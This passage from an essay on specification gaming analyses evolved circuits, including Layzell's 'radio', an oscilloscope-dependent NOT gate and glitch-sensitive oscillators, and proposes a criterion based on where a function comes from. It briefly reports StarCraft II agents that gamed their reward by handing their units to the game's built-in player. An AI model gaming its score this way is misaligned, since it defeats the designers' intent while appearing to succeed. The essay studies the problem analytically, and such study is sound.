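Krakovna and colleagues' idea of a false assumption does apply to the radio. Layzell's formula was based on the assumption that a fairly steady output signal was evidence that the circuit was oscillating, which was false in that laboratory. Because this assumption concerned the source of the signal, it suggests a different way to distinguish the two circuits.

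### Inside the device or outside it

Perhaps a circuit is an exploit when the function its designer wanted comes from its surroundings instead of the circuit itself. Salon hinted at this when it contrasted internal feedback loops with the hum of a nearby computer.

The tone discriminator does well by this criterion. Like any such circuit, it needed power and the two tones from outside, but it told the tones apart using something in the chip. Even the grey cells are inside the device if "the device" means the piece of silicon, though not if it means only the parts connected on the wiring diagram.

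The radio does badly, because on Bird and Layzell's account the oscillation came from PCs and the circuit supplied only the amplification.

The criterion also correctly classifies Thompson's early circuits that copied their input, because the measuring equipment was in effect distinguishing the tones.

Dharna and colleagues describe a software case with the same structure. Researchers were training programs to command units in the battle game StarCraft II. The rewards rose as hoped, but the programs had learned to move their units out of the area in which they controlled them. The game then handed the units to its own built-in player, which was fairly good at fighting and did the work for them.

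Dharna and colleagues also note that the boundary between a system and its surroundings makes no difference to an optimisation process. The search uses only the score, so people have to draw the boundary themselves. Two of Layzell's other results show how hard that can be.

### A NOT gate that needed an oscilloscope

The first comes from his early attempt to evolve a NOT gate from a random starting population. After about 2,500 generations he had a circuit that behaved almost perfectly, scoring around 133,000 out of a possible 140,000. But it did not use the 0 V supply line. Current has to flow from the positive supply to 0 V, so in theory the circuit should not have worked.

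The missing path ran through the oscilloscope that Layzell was using to watch the output. An oscilloscope draws very little current from a circuit, but it does draw some, because its input behaves like a resistor of 10 million ohms connected to 0 V. With a 2.8-volt supply, no more than

2.8 V / 10,000,000 Ω = 0.28 microamps

could flow through it, which was enough. When Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope, the gate stopped working.

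The evolved NOT gate relied on an oscilloscope, so it fails if any dependence on something outside the circuit counts as failure. But the oscilloscope acted as a plain resistor, which an ordinary one-transistor NOT gate also needs, and it did not invert the signal. Bird and Layzell report that the circuit worked in a SPICE simulation with a resistance in place of the oscilloscope. Soldering a 10-million-ohm resistor to the board would presumably make the real gate self-contained.

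The result also shows that "outside the device" and "unmodelled" are different. The NOT gate depended on its surroundings, but a simulator could reproduce it once the simulation included the missing resistor. The gate also scored almost the same when Layzell swapped in other transistor boards, so it did not depend on the quirks of particular transistors. The tone discriminator seems to have depended on nothing unusual outside its chip, yet simulation never reproduced it.

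Layzell put a 100,000-ohm resistor in the input line, partly to stop circuits from drawing their power from the input signal, which he considered undesirable in a digital device. He had not thought to guard the output in a similar way. When he later evolved a NOT gate with ten transistors available, he remarked that it did not rely on the oscilloscope, so he evidently saw the earlier dependence on it as a defect.

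### Oscillators that stopped with a soldering iron

In the other result, evolved oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench from the mains. When Bird and Layzell loaded the circuit onto the board again, it oscillated whether the iron was on or off. This suggests that the oscillators were not drawing on the iron the way the radio drew on the PCs.

They concluded that the circuit was sensitive to tiny, brief changes in its supply voltage, which reached it despite good laboratory power supplies and extensive filtering. The iron had never been helping the circuit to oscillate, but disconnecting the iron probably caused one of these changes and stopped the oscillation.

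The circuit oscillated only if the program set the board's switches in the original order, even though other orders produced the same final pattern of open and closed switches. Bird and Layzell suggest that the original order left some initial condition, such as a charge, that the circuit needed to start. The bit string therefore did not fully describe the design, because it did not include the loading order.

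This circuit is legitimate by the boundary criterion because, once started, it generated its own oscillation. It was still useless as a product, since unplugging an appliance in the same room could stop it. The criterion can identify where a function comes from, but it doesn't measure reliability.

These cases suggest a more exact criterion: what someone would have to add for the circuit to work alone. The NOT gate needs a resistor. The soldering-iron oscillator needs only instructions for loading it. The radio needs a source of steady oscillation near 25 kHz, which is what Layzell was trying to evolve.

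### Where the criterion fails

Even this version isn't enough on its own, because engineers often leave the hardest part of a job to something outside the device. Many chips take their timing from a separate quartz crystal. Some electric clocks count the cycles of the mains supply, so they depend on a distant power station for their timing. These clocks are designed to use the same 50 Hz signal that Layzell excluded from his frequency score as mains hum.

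A crystal radio depends on its surroundings even more than Layzell's circuit did. It has no battery, so the radio wave supplies both the signal and the energy that drives the earphone, whereas Layzell's circuit had its own power supply. Nobody calls a crystal radio a cheat, because its purpose is to receive radio waves. If Layzell had wanted to detect interference from PCs, his circuit would have been a promising start, although he would have had to find out whether it really detected that interference.

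The criterion can also pass circuits that deserve no credit. Suppose one of Layzell's candidates had amplified only the noise of its own transistors. Its output would have come entirely from inside the device, and the amplitude term would have raised its score, but it would not have been an oscillator. The high-current SPICE circuits also use nothing from their surroundings, yet they don't work when built.

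The criterion adds a question that an experimenter can answer in the lab without knowing what the designer intended. Unplugging the oscilloscope and replacing it with a resistance in simulation showed what it had contributed to the NOT gate. Switching off the PCs could have shown what they contributed to the radio. Such tests find the source of a function and may reveal a dependence that the score doesn't show.

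They can't show whether the circuit was allowed to use that source. To decide that, the criterion has to refer to the task. In 1996, Thompson ruled out a clock, so a tone discriminator that counted the cycles of a stray 6 MHz signal would have avoided the problem he set. In the later robustness experiment, he and Layzell supplied such a signal themselves, so it was legitimate for the evolved circuit to take its timing from outside.
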